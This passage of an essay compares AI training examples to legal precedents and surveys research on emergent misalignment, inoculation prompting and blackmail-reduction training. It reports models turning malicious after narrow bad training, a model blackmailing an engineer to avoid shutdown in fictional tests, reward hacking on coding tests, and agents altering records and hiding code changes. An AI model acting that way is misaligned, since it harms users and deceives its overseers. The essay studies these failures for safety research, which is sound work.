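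Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 prompts, most of them on other subjects. Every set of wrong answers produced a misaligned model, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

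The bad advice fit both a narrow rule about misleading car owners and a broad one about behaving like a villain. The model learned the broad one, an extremely loose reading of the examples. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason inside the model, a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. When they strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model became malicious, and when they weakened it in the retrained copies, the malice subsided.

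*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in four models whose internals are public. The search covered a million web documents of the kind used in pretraining, and the closest matches included many stories about villains and domination. The models seem to have learned the villain character long before they saw any bad advice, much as a lawyer's education makes some readings of a case occur to her before others.

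A model's background can also lead it to rules that no lawyer would think of. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers were harmless, but the model still became somewhat misaligned. Bloustein could exclude absurd rules by relying on lawyers' shared sense of what counts as a reason, but developers cannot assume that a model shares it.

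### The same flaws, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the broad misalignment did not appear in this version or when the code was secure. The answers in the teaching version still contained security flaws, so the stated purpose changed what the model learned from them.

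This is awkward for a realist who ignores stated purposes and looks only at results. A table listing only the code the model wrote would not explain why one set of examples made the model malicious and the other did not. But Oliphant wanted to record the facts of each case as well as the result, and the user's request is one of those facts. A teacher who asked for flawed code got what she wanted, while a programmer who expected working code was cheated. The classroom experiment shows that results are a poor guide without the circumstances, but it does not show that the model learned from anyone's explanation.

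Tan and colleagues developed the idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. They trained GPT-4.1 on simple math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. The model then did both in unrelated conversations. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every problem, and removed the instruction before testing. This time the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

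The problems and answers were the same each time. In Goodhart's terms, the instruction identified which feature of the examples was material. A lawyer might compare the examples to a decision that a court reached only because a statute required it, which offers little guidance once the legislature repeals the statute.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar test with 3,372 instructions, half of them used for training. The training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the researchers asked for brevity during training, the model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

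The technique also works on insecure code. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it after training. The model still wrote insecure code but showed almost none of the broader malice. Their explanation is that the sentence already makes bad behavior likely, so training has less to change in the model's general character.

The wording has to describe the behavior. A similar sentence that didn't mention flaws in the code had no protective effect. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil, a difference that would have been hard to predict. Some later instructions about code could still bring out the malice. Developers can influence what an AI learns from an example by what they write beside it, but they can't be sure what it will learn.

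### Refusing blackmail with and without reasons

To find out whether reasons matter, as opposed to requests and instructions, researchers need examples that keep the situation and the decision the same and change only the explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, came close to this. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible.

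Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model did not take the unethical option. The rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced a new set of answers by temporarily telling the model to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight, and again kept only those that avoided misconduct. These answers more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often just passed over it. Training on the new answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

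This is the strongest evidence here against studying results alone. The decisions in the two sets were equally good, so a follower of Oliphant would have treated them as equally good precedents, but the model learned far more from one set than from the other. The comparison isn't perfect, because the temporary instructions may have improved the answers in other ways. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the results were similar when the researchers made the sets the same size.

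A third kind of example was a conversation in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had no opportunity to misbehave. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, matching the best of the other training sets, which used 28 times as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

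Bad reasoning can spread in the same way, even from examples that reach a good result. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) studied programming problems on which a model could cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. They had a model write solutions under an instruction that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained models on the remaining 146 without the instruction. After this training, GPT-4o cheated more often than before. Azarbal notes that this can happen even when the new problems are exactly the same kind as the training problems.

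The written reasoning in the examples may explain it. Half of the 146 mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. If so, the examples resemble a judicial opinion that reaches the right result but states a bad rule for later judges to follow. One reader guessed that training on the final code without the reasoning would remove most of the effect, but the researchers had not tried this. Two newer models that often cheated before this training cheated less after it, but ordinary training reduced their cheating more.

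Including reasons in training examples does not always have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that behaved well, with explanations of why they had rejected the alternative, and a second copy on documents about systems that behaved badly. After both copies had ordinary training in math, coding and reasoning, they still gave different answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations and tasks, they showed no consistent difference, and the copy trained on documents about bad behavior did better on one test.

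Anthropic's documents had a more lasting effect, possibly because Anthropic followed them with training in harmless behavior, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. Stories about well-behaved AI, combined with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitutional documents survived further training. This contrast and the experiment on the charter's missing clauses suggest that explanations work best when examples support them. Kutasov and colleagues reached the same conclusion, which is close to what Caputo had proposed by analogy with law.

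Examples can also teach a lot by themselves. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports training Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described certain traits and then on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations made the model show the traits reliably, including in new kinds of situations.

If reasons affect what a model learns, judicial opinions may be better training material than Oliphant would have thought. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes law as a neglected source of knowledge about how AI systems should behave. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that statutes and case law can "coach" these systems. A realist would point out that opinions often leave out what moved the judge. That omission matters less for training a model than for predicting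 courts, because a developer may prefer a model that follows the official reasons to one that shares the judge's dislike of an unrepentant general. A model could still learn the wrong rule from a good opinion, and developers would have to test for that.

### Asking the model what it learned

The ship experiment provides the best evidence for judging a model by what it does. After the 164 contrary examples, the copy trained on the charter seldom followed it. But the versions trained with and without those examples answered the researchers' questions about the charter about equally well, and were about equally likely to claim that they preferred following rules to making money, so the interviews could not show which one would follow the charter.

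In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a ship. The model often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the profitable ship anyway. The American judges in the war crimes experiment also discussed precedents that apparently did not affect their decisions.

A model's statements are still useful evidence alongside its behavior. Wang and colleagues found that models rewarded for giving bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning, which was an accurate warning. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But a developer who relied only on statements would have been badly misled about the ships.

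Testing behavior on new cases can also mislead, because those cases may closely resemble the training examples. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing anyone. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on examples so close to the test can hide a problem without removing much of it. In later work on a wider range of simulated jobs, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabeling a transcript.

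### Where the comparison with judges fails

Llewellyn's judge reads a precedent narrowly because she dislikes where it leads. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model read its examples narrowly to protect a result it preferred. The model trained on the charter largely abandoned it after 164 contrary examples, while US Supreme Court justices who had dissented from a precedent usually kept voting against it. This is partly because training changes the model directly, whereas a precedent only gives a judge a reason to change her vote. A model that already had goals and could tell that it was being trained might have a motive to resist, but these experiments did not test for that.

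Training also favors some rules over others, so the choice is much less open than Cohen's argument suggests. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer and no sample answers to copy, could also produce broad misalignment. They concluded that malice is "easy to specify", probably because the model already contains a representation of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes 29 ways of adjusting the pace of training on one model and one subject. None made the model better behaved in general while fitting the training examples as well.

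Which rule a model favors depends partly on the training method. Baines and colleagues found that, in Google's Gemma 4, reading about the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and the model mostly chose profit. A law student may also learn differently from lectures than from practice, but nobody can give the same student both educations and compare the results.

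Developers may be able to teach a model how to interpret principles instead of giving it one fixed set of rules. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) paired each training request with principles chosen at random from a large pool, so the model had to learn to reason from whatever principles it received. The paper reports that this skill carried over to principles the model had never seen. This training resembles a legal education more than a list of precedents, though a general skill in applying principles could include the skill Llewellyn described in getting around them.

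The most important practical difference is that developers don't have to wait for a lawsuit. A court that worries its last decision was too broad can clarify it only when someone brings a suitable case. Quill can write the request about the lost key this afternoon, see what his chatbot does and add an example if it refuses. Corrections can also take few examples; Wang and colleagues used about 200 good ones to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But a small number of bad examples can also do damage, and a developer who never thinks of the lost key won't test that request or correct the chatbot's response to it.
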